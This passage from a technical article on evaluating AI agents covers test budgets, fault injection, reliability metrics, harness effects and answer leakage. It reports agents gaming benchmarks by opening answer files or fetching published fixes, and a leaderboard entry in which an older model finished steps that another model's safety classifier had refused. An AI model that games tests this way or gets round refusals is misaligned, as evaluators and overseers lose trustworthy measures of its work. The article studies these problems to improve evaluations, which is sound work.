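The best way to spend a budget depends on what each item costs. The earlier estimates were about 10 hours to write and check a task, and $1.69 for a run. Suppose that a simulated service takes 11 hours, one for each endpoint (which is optimistic), and that labor costs $60 an hour. A service then costs $660 and a task $600. The first row shows the earlier plan with 60 services and 120 tasks, assuming two tasks per service and equal weights:

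| Services | Tasks | Runs per task | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 5 | $112,600 | 3.6 points |
| 60 | 120 | 20 | $115,700 | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 240 | 5 | $185,600 | 2.7 points |
| 120 | 240 | 5 | $225,200 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 240 | 5 | $152,600 | 3.9 points |

Going from five runs to 20 is the cheapest improvement, adding less than 3% to the cost, but the gains soon level off. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of 3.3 points, and to reduce it further the team has to write more tasks. The last row shows the risk of writing them all for a few familiar services. That plan costs $40,000 more than the original and is less precise, even though it has twice as many tasks.

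For a given budget, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest error is

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{V_{\text{task}}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a task}}{\text{cost of a run}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12}{0.11}\times\frac{600}{1.69}} \approx 20.$$

A similar calculation gives about four tasks per service. A team with fewer than four should write more tasks for the services it has, and a team with more should add services. Teams don't need to follow these numbers closely. Spending about the original budget on 35 services with four tasks each and 20 runs per task would reduce the error only from 3.6 to 3.3 points, and would leave 25 services untested.

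If the tasks already exist, running another task costs no more than repeating one, so the most precise average comes from running as many different tasks as possible once each. But running each task only once doesn't measure consistency. A sensible compromise for AutomationBench's 600 public tasks would be to run all of them once and then repeat a random 100 four more times, which makes 1,000 runs and costs $1,690. The team can calculate pass@1 from the first run of every task and pass^5 from the 100 repeated tasks.

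Some evaluations run the least stable tasks more often than the rest. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, used eight earlier rounds to find the 23 least stable of its 42 tasks. It ran those on four layouts each and the other 19 on one, for 111 runs in total. The overall score varied less than with three runs of every task, which would have taken 126 runs. The study averaged each task's results across layouts before combining the tasks, so the extra runs didn't give the unstable tasks more weight.

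This method reduces only the run-to-run part of the error, and it requires knowing in advance which tasks are unstable. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that dividing tasks between groups according to their variance likewise requires a pilot or past results. Running the first 30 finished tasks five times each costs about $250 and gives the team a rough estimate of $V_{\text{task}}$ and $V_{\text{run}}$ before it pays for the other 90.

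## Testing under faults, rewording and changed interfaces

Repeated runs under identical conditions show how much an agent's results vary on their own. In real use, the conditions also vary, because services time out, people word the same request differently and providers rename fields. To measure the effect of one kind of disturbance, a tester runs the same tasks with and without it and compares the success rates.

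### Keeping the task the same

A disturbed task is a fair test only if it still asks for the same result and the agent can still reach it.

The tester injects faults through a proxy between the agent and its tools, as for silent faults. The proxy returns a timeout, an error code or part of a reply. The fault is best tied to a call that every correct solution must make, such as the first read of the Meridian tier sheet, because a fault tied to the fifth call would hit each agent at a different point. Two scripts then check the task. One that retries must pass, which shows that the task is still solvable, and one that never retries must fail, which shows that the fault has an effect. If the proxy returns only part of a list, the agent needs a way to get the rest, such as a marker for the next page.

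Tests of write timeouts need two versions, one in which the proxy drops the request and one in which it delivers the request but drops the reply. In the second, the executive team has already received the win notice, so an agent that retries without checking sends a duplicate. The grader should therefore require exactly one email.

Rewording is harder to check because it can change the task. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One original request asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. In an example of a stronger style of rewording, a customer who would like to leave after 11 a.m. becomes one who wants nothing before 11, which turns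 a preference into a condition. The published procedure only cleans up the formatting and drops versions shorter than ten characters, so it would miss both changes.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) treats two requests as equivalent if a correct solution to either leaves the data in the same state, so the same grader can check both. But the grader can't detect a rewording that changes the correct result. To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the original request should read the new version and list the data changes it requires, and the team can compare that list with the grader's assertions.

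To test interface changes, Rabanser and colleagues rename fields (flight_number becomes flightNumber), turn 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wrap each reply in an extra layer. They also rename the parameters in the tool descriptions, and a translator converts the agent's calls back before the service executes them, so the data and the grader stay the same. A tester can check such a translator by converting replies to the new format and back, which should leave every value unchanged. If the translator shortened both "economy" and "basic economy" to "Y", no agent could tell the two fares apart, and this check would catch the error.

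### Why a weak agent can score well

The usual measure of robustness is the ratio

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate with the disturbance}}{\text{normal success rate}},\ 1\right).$$

Take two agents that each do 100 tasks:

| Agent | Passes normally | Passes with faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| Weak | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |

The weak agent looks more robust, although the strong one completes nearly four times as many tasks under faults. A weak agent has few successes to lose, and those are probably on short tasks with few calls that could go wrong. On Princeton University's latest leaderboard, all three agents with accuracy below 30% have a perfect fault score of 1.00.

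Gains can also cancel losses in the ratio. If the weak agent failed 8 of the 20 tasks it normally passes but passed 7 others by luck, it would still score 0.95. The ratio is noisy when the normal success rate is low. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, as assumed in the previous section, one run per task in each condition gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the strong agent and 0.20 for the weak one. A team should publish both success rates next to the ratio and run each task several times in both conditions.

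### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues combined these tests with repeated runs, confidence ratings and a check for rule violations. The final version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models released over 24 months, using the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web, running code and reading files. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The study then repeated the tasks with each kind of disturbance.

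| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | $(2\hat p-1)^2$ for each task, then the average |
| Consistency | Kinds of action | Similarity of the mix of actions in two runs (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where *v* is the average relative spread of cost, time and similar quantities |
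| Robustness | Faults, interface changes, rewording | The ratio above, once for each |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and result (1 or 0) |
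| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the runs with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Within consistency, the two action measures count as one. Predictability is the Brier score. The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

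The newer models confirm the earlier finding that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's latest table gives these results for the 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 55% | 80% |
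| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to interface changes | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Rewording lowered task completion more than the other two disturbances did. At the average ratio, an agent that normally completes 70% of its tasks would complete about 60% when hurried users type the requests.

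### Objections to the overall score

An agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate agent scores only 0.85. The range is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of the score and is already close to its maximum for most agents. The way the score is calculated therefore explains some of the gap between rising accuracy and flat reliability. The individual measures are better evidence. Outcome consistency, for example, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, so it has room to improve, and Rabanser and colleagues found only modest levels even among the newest models.

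Predictability also depends on accuracy, although the study aims to separate the two. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise its measured reliability just by solving more tasks.

The scores also depend on the weights. If consistency counted only outcomes, the top three agents would be within 0.01 of one another, apparently in reverse order. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time currently loses points, which makes sense for few companies other than those that audit every step. Rabanser and colleagues suggest dropping the consistency of actions where variety is useful.

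The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks. Each of the 26 airline tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and with the variances assumed earlier, a score on 26 tasks has a standard error of about seven points. The two benchmarks give different estimates of how much reliability has improved. Each ran in a single agent harness, and the GAIA harness originally let agents access the answers, a problem covered in the next section. Neither benchmark resembles a job like the Meridian deal, which involves several business services. Rabanser and colleagues list the small number of benchmarks and harnesses as limitations.

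### ReliabilityBench and ToolBench-X

ReliabilityBench has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs, with two runs per setting and 1,280 runs in total. With the original wording, Gemini passed 155 of 160 runs. With synonyms, irrelevant details, reordered conditions and corrections in mid-request, it passed 141, a ratio of 0.91. (Half of the runs in each group also had injected faults.)

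Gupta then tested each fault separately in 80 runs. The agents passed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between timeouts and rate limits about one time in five. Gupta also claims that single-run success overstates reliability by 20 to 40%, but the results don't show this, since rewording and faults together lowered success by about 13 points.

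ToolBench-X is much larger and much harder. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks with working tools and then damaged the tools in one of five ways. These are the average success rates of the 12 models they tested:

| Damage | What the agent encounters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value in an unexpected format | 58% |
| Specification drift | A tool that no longer matches its documentation | 42% |
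| Execution failure | A valid call that ends in a timeout or another error | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Incomplete or contradictory replies from several tools | 32% |
| Invocation error | An argument that gets lost or altered on its way to the tool | 26% |

Overall, the models completed between 21% and 51% of the tasks. The specification row also helps interpret Princeton's interface scores, because Princeton's test gives the agent a description with the new names, whereas in this one the agent has to discover that the description is out of date.

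Tian and colleagues took more care than most to keep the tasks solvable. A program ran each task twice, once with the clean tools and once along a recovery route with the damaged ones, and both runs had to give the reference answer. Of 1,250 candidate tasks, 1,142 passed the recovery-route check. Five reviewers then spent 800 hours on the candidates, repairing some and removing 144.

In a follow-up on 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher with clean tools. When a model failed, Tian and colleagues told it briefly what was wrong with the tools and let it continue, which recovered 60 to 80% of the loss. Ten extra rounds without this hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. This suggests the models could usually work around a problem once they knew what it was, but rarely identified it themselves. A live agent can't count on such hints, because the grader had to detect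 the failure before the model received one.

### Why the fault scores disagree

The agents Princeton tested keep 97% of their accuracy on average when tools fail, but the models on ToolBench-X complete only 18 to 46% of tasks with execution failures. Part of the difference is that the first number is a ratio and the second is a plain success rate. The results still conflict when both are expressed as ratios. Success with working tools can't exceed 100%, so a loss of at least 35 points means the ToolBench-X models keep at most 65% of their original success rate.

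The kind of fault can't be the main reason the Princeton study and ToolBench-X got different results. It clearly matters within ToolBench-X, where success ranges from 26% to 58% depending on the kind. About 90% of the faults in the Princeton study are announced errors, such as timeouts and refused connections, which agents notice far more often than silent faults. But ToolBench-X's execution failures are also timeouts and connection errors, and the models did worse on them than on the test as a whole.

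A better candidate is how often a fault reaches the agent. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the wrapper around the tool then retries up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

If about 2% of calls returned a visible fault, only 19% of ten-call runs would contain one. Even if half of those runs failed as a result, the ratio would still be about 0.90. According to the accompanying text, the agent does the retries itself, in which case 89% of ten-call runs would contain a fault. The software may differ from the pseudocode, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Any team that injects faults should log how many reach the agent.

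Fault frequency alone can't explain how often agents fail, because Gupta's agents received faults on roughly one call in six and still passed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts. Retrying usually worked in that test, whereas on ToolBench-X the agent may need another tool or a second source. Models on ToolBench-X most often responded to a first error by retrying the same tool (44 to 76% of cases), and those that retried more weren't consistently more accurate. Sigdel and Baral (2026) also found that overall success stayed low on *ToolMisuseBench*, a set of 6,800 tasks with replayable faults and limits on retries, when the faults included refused authorization and hard failures, which retrying doesn't fix.

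The scores probably differ mostly because of how many faults reach the agent and whether a simple retry clears them. A team could test this by running the same tasks under four conditions, combining each fault rate (2% or 20% of calls) with each type of fault (one that clears after one retry or one that requires another tool).

### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

An agent that can identify its doubtful results is easier to use safely, because a person can check those and leave the rest. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match actual success rates, so that tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures, using the AUROC from the discussion of model judges.

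An agent can have one without the other. Suppose that two agents each succeed in seven of ten runs:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its seven successes | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence in its three failures | 70% | 50% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, since it claims 70% and succeeds 70% of the time, but its ratings don't show which three results are wrong. The second agent's percentages are far off, but a company could catch all three failures by accepting only results rated above 55%. The Brier score is nearly the same for both agents, so it is a poor substitute for the other measures.

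Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or fallen on GAIA. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's leaderboard succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.54 for discrimination and 0.81 on the Brier score. An agent with the same success rate that always claimed 100% confidence would score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.80. The leaderboard agent's confidence ratings are therefore nearly useless for deciding which of its results to check.

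### Rare but serious failures

The Princeton safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those runs. A model judge rates severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 8% of runs scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 2% of runs (1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98). Over 10,000 jobs, the first would commit 800 low-severity violations and the second 200 high-severity ones.

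The severity levels are also inconsistent and should be checked before anyone relies on them. The judge's instructions classify a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the same range counts as medium in the safety score. A team should write its own list of grave failures, such as paying the wrong supplier or deleting customer records, and report the number of these failures separately from any average.

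Observing no grave failures is weak evidence here, as it was when comparing a simulation with the real service. After 300 independent runs without a grave failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%, or 100 grave failures in 10,000 jobs. An agent with that rate would complete 300 runs without one about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a grave failure, which would cost around $5,000 at $1.69 each. If one grave failure occurs in the 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

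The runs also have to be independent. If the team runs 60 tasks five times each, and whether the agent fails badly depends entirely on the task, it has only 60 independent observations and the bound is about 5%. For the 26 airline tasks, the bound would be about 11% even if the agent had no grave failures. A check that misses 20% of grave failures raises the bound further, for example from 1% to 1.25%.

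## Effects of the test setup on the score

Besides the deliberate faults and rewordings in the previous section, unintended differences in the test setup can also change a score. These include differences in the memory available to each run, the tools the agent uses to reach the services, and the files it can open. A change in score caused by the setup rather than the agent is called a test artefact. An artefact can make one agent look better than another simply because the two were run in different setups, whereas broken tasks and chance variation distort scores even when the setup is fixed.

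### Memory and time

In early 2026 Anthropic noticed that its scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because the containers (the isolated environments in which the agent works) crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers guaranteed each container that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

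For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company ran the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks with six levels of resources. These three show the pattern:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success, compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
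| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes caused by the limit. This changed the score little, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. At most 1.6 points of that gain could have come from runs that no longer crashed, so more than half came from runs that hadn't been crashing. The extra memory had made the tasks easier. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the method from scratch and need very little memory, so the limit affects which approaches work.

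This is why the guaranteed amount and the hard limit should be separate settings. The guarantee gives each run what the task needs, the gap above it allows for short peaks, and the limit stops the task from getting easier. Anthropic recommends setting the gap so that scores at the guarantee and at the limit differ by no more than chance. But a small test will pass that check whatever the limit, because it can't detect even a large difference. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter. With the run-to-run variance assumed earlier, ruling out a difference of more than two points takes about 2,400 runs at each setting (600 tasks run four times each), even if the two scores come out equal.

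The effect of memory and time limits on the score depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that lifting both limits on Terminal-Bench 2 added 5 to 10 points, mostly from a handful of tasks that kept timing out.

All of these were coding tasks. An office agent needs little memory of its own, because the services do the processing and the agent only sends requests, so time limits matter more. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls, thinks for 12 seconds before each one and waits two seconds for each reply. It finishes in seven minutes. If 100 parallel runs slow the service down to ten seconds per reply, the same run takes 11 minutes and fails under a ten-minute limit. A limit on steps, like AutomationBench's 50, avoids this, and so does a clock that stops while the agent waits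 for a service. Raising a time limit probably has the same two effects as adding memory. At first it lets agents finish runs that slow replies would have pushed past the limit, and then it gives them time for searches and checks they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic also saw pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but didn't measure the effect. A team comparing two agents can alternate their runs so that both are tested at the same times of day. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than three percentage points with skepticism until the setups are documented and matched. That threshold comes from coding tests, and nobody seems to have established one for tests with business services.

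### Runs that the setup spoiled

Some runs will fail because of the setup even if the team is careful, and how the team counts them affects the score. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of the original runs as infrastructure failures. It kept the runs that timed out and graded whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of those timed-out runs passed.

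Leaving out spoiled runs is harmless only if faults occur at random, and they probably don't, because a longer run has more chances for one to occur. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 300 short tasks and 40% of 300 long ones has a true success rate of 60%. If faults spoil 5% of the short runs and 25% of the long ones, 318 of the 510 usable runs are successes, which gives a measured rate of 62%.

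| Treatment of the 90 spoiled runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 53% |
| Leave them out | 62% |
| Repeat them until they finish | 60% |

A team should repeat a run only when the agent didn't cause the fault. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, repeats any run that fails before the agent starts work and scores everything after that, so an agent can't get a second attempt by breaking its own network connection. But this rule also counts an outage halfway through a run against the agent. With simulated services, a team can usually tell from the server logs whether the agent or an outage caused the fault. If a service failed for every active run at once, the team should repeat the affected runs.

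The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, tested the same open models through several providers and got different scores. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others sent empty or cut-off replies. One never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. The type of interface can matter even more. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own interface and the common standard one. The simplest precaution is to reproduce a known score through the chosen provider before testing anything new.

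### How finely to divide the tools

Better tools make a better agent, and a company that uses the model and tools together gets the benefit. But people misread the score if they credit the model with the gain from the tools.

Shepard and Salimans ran AutomationBench with three sets of tools:

| Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the original API descriptions (the default) | 9.6% | 1.5% |
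| Simpler tools based on Zapier's own actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the Zapier tools that the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Between the first row and the last, Gemini gained more points (4.7, about half its original score), but Haiku gained more in proportion, since its 2.3 points more than doubled its score. Gemini still failed 86% of the tasks when it had exactly the tools it needed, so clumsy descriptions and a weak search can't have been its main problem. The last row probably overstates how much they mattered, because the list of tools also gives away part of the plan, as it did in Rai's test. The leaderboard uses the default tools, so a company whose agents will work through Zapier's actions would learn more from the second row.

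These sets differ in several ways at once: the wording, the number of tools and whether the agent has to search. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, varied only how finely the tools were divided. They wrote 81 tasks in nine areas, such as smart homes and warehouses, and offered the same functions, data and requests through four interfaces. To put a living room into night mode, an agent with the finest tools has to set individual devices. With four tools it can call one for room modes, and with a single tool called "smart_home" it has to describe the whole operation in the arguments. Nine small models did every task three times with each interface, 8,748 runs in all:

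| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. The published gains of 16.4% over the most fine-grained tools and 33.6% over the single tool are relative and correspond to about 7 and 13 percentage points. With many tools, the agent has to find the right ones and chain them together. With a single tool, its name doesn't describe what it can do, and more than a quarter of runs ended without a call. The figures for arguments are only roughly comparable, since the reference solution to one request has eight calls with the most fine-grained tools and three calls with the set of four.

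Paschalides and colleagues also point out that a model with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface beat a model with 20.9 billion parameters and a poor interface. This is weak evidence that the interface matters, because the small model also won when both had the same four tools (61% against 44%). More than half of the larger model's runs ended in errors, mainly badly formed calls.

All nine models were small enough to run on a single local machine, and the result may not hold for stronger ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents that had one generic tool for sending any request to a company platform's API. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these agents completed 73.5% of tasks, more than agents with specially designed tools, a web browser or a terminal. A capable model can evidently use a single broad tool that a small model struggles with, so no one number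 of tools is best for every model.

Comparisons of tool sets also go wrong when the agent ignores the tools it is supposed to use. In an experiment in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents had an MCP connection to the code-hosting service GitHub, but only 6 of 21 runs used the MCP tools alone, and another 6 used only the command line. Telling the agents which tools to use made little difference, but changing the configuration worked better. The same behavior could invalidate a fault test, because an agent that contacts a service directly bypasses the proxy that injects the faults. Each run's trajectory shows how the agent reached the service.

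### What the harness lets the model remember

The largest recorded harness effect for a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

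| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort. The best result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the likely mechanism using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away its own low score, but ARC Prize's later figures for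 GPT-6 Astra show an effect at least as large in percentage points.

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement over Sol, but 37 of the apparent 92 points came from switching harnesses.

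Long office tasks can have the same problem. An agent might read the routing policy for the Meridian deal in its fifth call and write the notices in its thirtieth. If the harness has removed the policy from the model's context by then, the agent has to look it up again or guess. A tester who saves only the messages between the agent and the services won't see the cause, so the log should record the model's full input at each step.

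ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. A common, simple harness is fairer for comparing models from different providers. A company that wants to know how its own agent will perform should test it with the harness it plans to run.

### How much harnesses usually matter

Researchers disagree about whether such large effects are typical. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that among leading models the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each. Moving from a minimal harness to one with retries, self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Within each harness, the models' scores differed by only 2.5 to 5 points.

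The design favored that result because the three models were chosen for their similar scores on a public leaderboard, and the minimal harness couldn't retry a failed call. The paper also counts six of nine comparisons in which two models swapped places between harnesses. But with two runs of 100 tasks, chance typically moves the gap between two models by about 3.5 points, so several of those swaps may be noise.

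Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by rerunning the same harness. They tested seven models in three finished coding harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as a plain rerun. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the 12 differences between two harnesses were within five points. Among the exceptions, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The deficit with the Qwen model was associated with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode didn't continue.

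Two other tests had similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in results, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) used workflows closer to office work, and scores differed between harnesses by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and by 39.2 points for a Qwen model.

Finished harnesses seem to differ by less than 10 percentage points in most cases. Larger gaps appear when a harness loses something the model needs, such as its earlier reasoning or the end of a reply, or is badly connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Before reporting that a harness is bad, a team should check for cut-off replies, rejected calls and missing files, then rerun both harnesses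 unchanged to see how much the scores vary between identical runs.

### Which model did the work

A leaderboard score for one model can include work done by another. In November 2026, Zapier's leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 "with Opus 5 Fallback" at 31.4%. When Fable's safety classifier refused a step, the older model Opus 5 completed it and Fable then continued the task. Opus contributed to 260 of the 657 tasks, and any successes among them count towards the score.

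The entry passed about 206 tasks, but the published figures don't show how many of those needed Opus. Fable's pass rate on the 397 tasks it handled alone could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all the passes needed Opus, to 52%, if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is so wide that the 31.4% score is a poor measure of Fable itself. The stated cost is also too low, because it covers only Fable's share of the work. Zapier discloses these limitations and leaves the entry out of its comparison by business domain.

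It is reasonable to test the combination if a company intends to use it, and several newer entries also rely on their provider's default fallback. Other tests treat refusals differently. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of speeding up AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 ran into safety-policy errors on 10 of the 20 tasks. The test excluded those tasks from its results for the model, so the model's averages cover a different set of tasks from the other models' averages.

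How a team counts refusals can affect the score more than the difference between two models. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 tasks and passes 48 of the others. It scores 48% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the team leaves them out. If a fallback model attempts the refused tasks and passes half of them, the score is 58%. To make the score clear, a team can log which model answered each call, add up the cost of all the calls, and publish the number of refusals. When it compares two agents and excludes refused tasks, it should use only the tasks that both attempted.

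### Answers within the agent's reach

So far the setup has mostly hidden what an agent can do. It can also let the agent pass without doing the work.

When Princeton University's researchers audited their setup for GAIA, the test of general assistants, they found three routes to the answers:

- Each task came with an input file that also held the correct answer. The agent was supposed to get only one part of the file, but could open the folder where the whole file lay.
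- The path to each attachment contained the benchmark's name, which told the agent what it was taking part in.
- Several websites host copies of the answers, and many tasks require browsing the web. In many cases the agent went straight to one of these copies.

The researchers removed the answers from the input files and the name from the paths, and blocked the common sites that host copies. The audit also found faults that had lowered scores, which a check for cheating alone would have missed. A missing software component made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, and the agent could read files from restricted folders but had no matching way to write them.

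Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much such leaks can be worth. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own model, Composer. The study used SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are real software faults that somebody has since repaired, so the repair is often available online or in the project's saved history. A second model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, without knowing which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known repair. Cursor then deleted the history before each run and blocked all network access except to a list of software repositories:

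| Model | Usual setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model did worst.

If 63% of the successes used a known repair, they made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some repairs from training. The drop doesn't measure cheating alone, because the restrictions also removed legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that agents looked for answers more often when they were instructed to keep working without stopping.

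Leaked answers can distort the measured gain from one model to another even more than they distort a single score. On a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the usual setup, a gain of 14.8 points. In the restricted setup, where the models couldn't reach the answers, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of 6.0 points, which is nearly 60% smaller.

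The problem also occurs in setups other than Cursor's and with models other than Claude. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, the models fetched the published repair in 71% of them. Liu and Han therefore discarded those results and cut off the network. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on several benchmarks without solving any tasks.

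A simulated company has no published repair to copy, but its data can reveal answers in less obvious ways. A decoy customer's internal identifier might contain the word "decoy", or all the relevant records might have been created in the same second, after hundreds of irrelevant ones. An agent that picked up on such a pattern would do well in the test, but the pattern wouldn't help it in real work.

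### Closing the shortcuts

Five measures cover most of these routes.

1. **Keep the grader away from the agent.** The grader should run after the agent has stopped, on a saved copy of the data, with its code and results where the agent can't read or change them. It still needs the same software versions as the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used, and 13 runs failed because of the mismatch.

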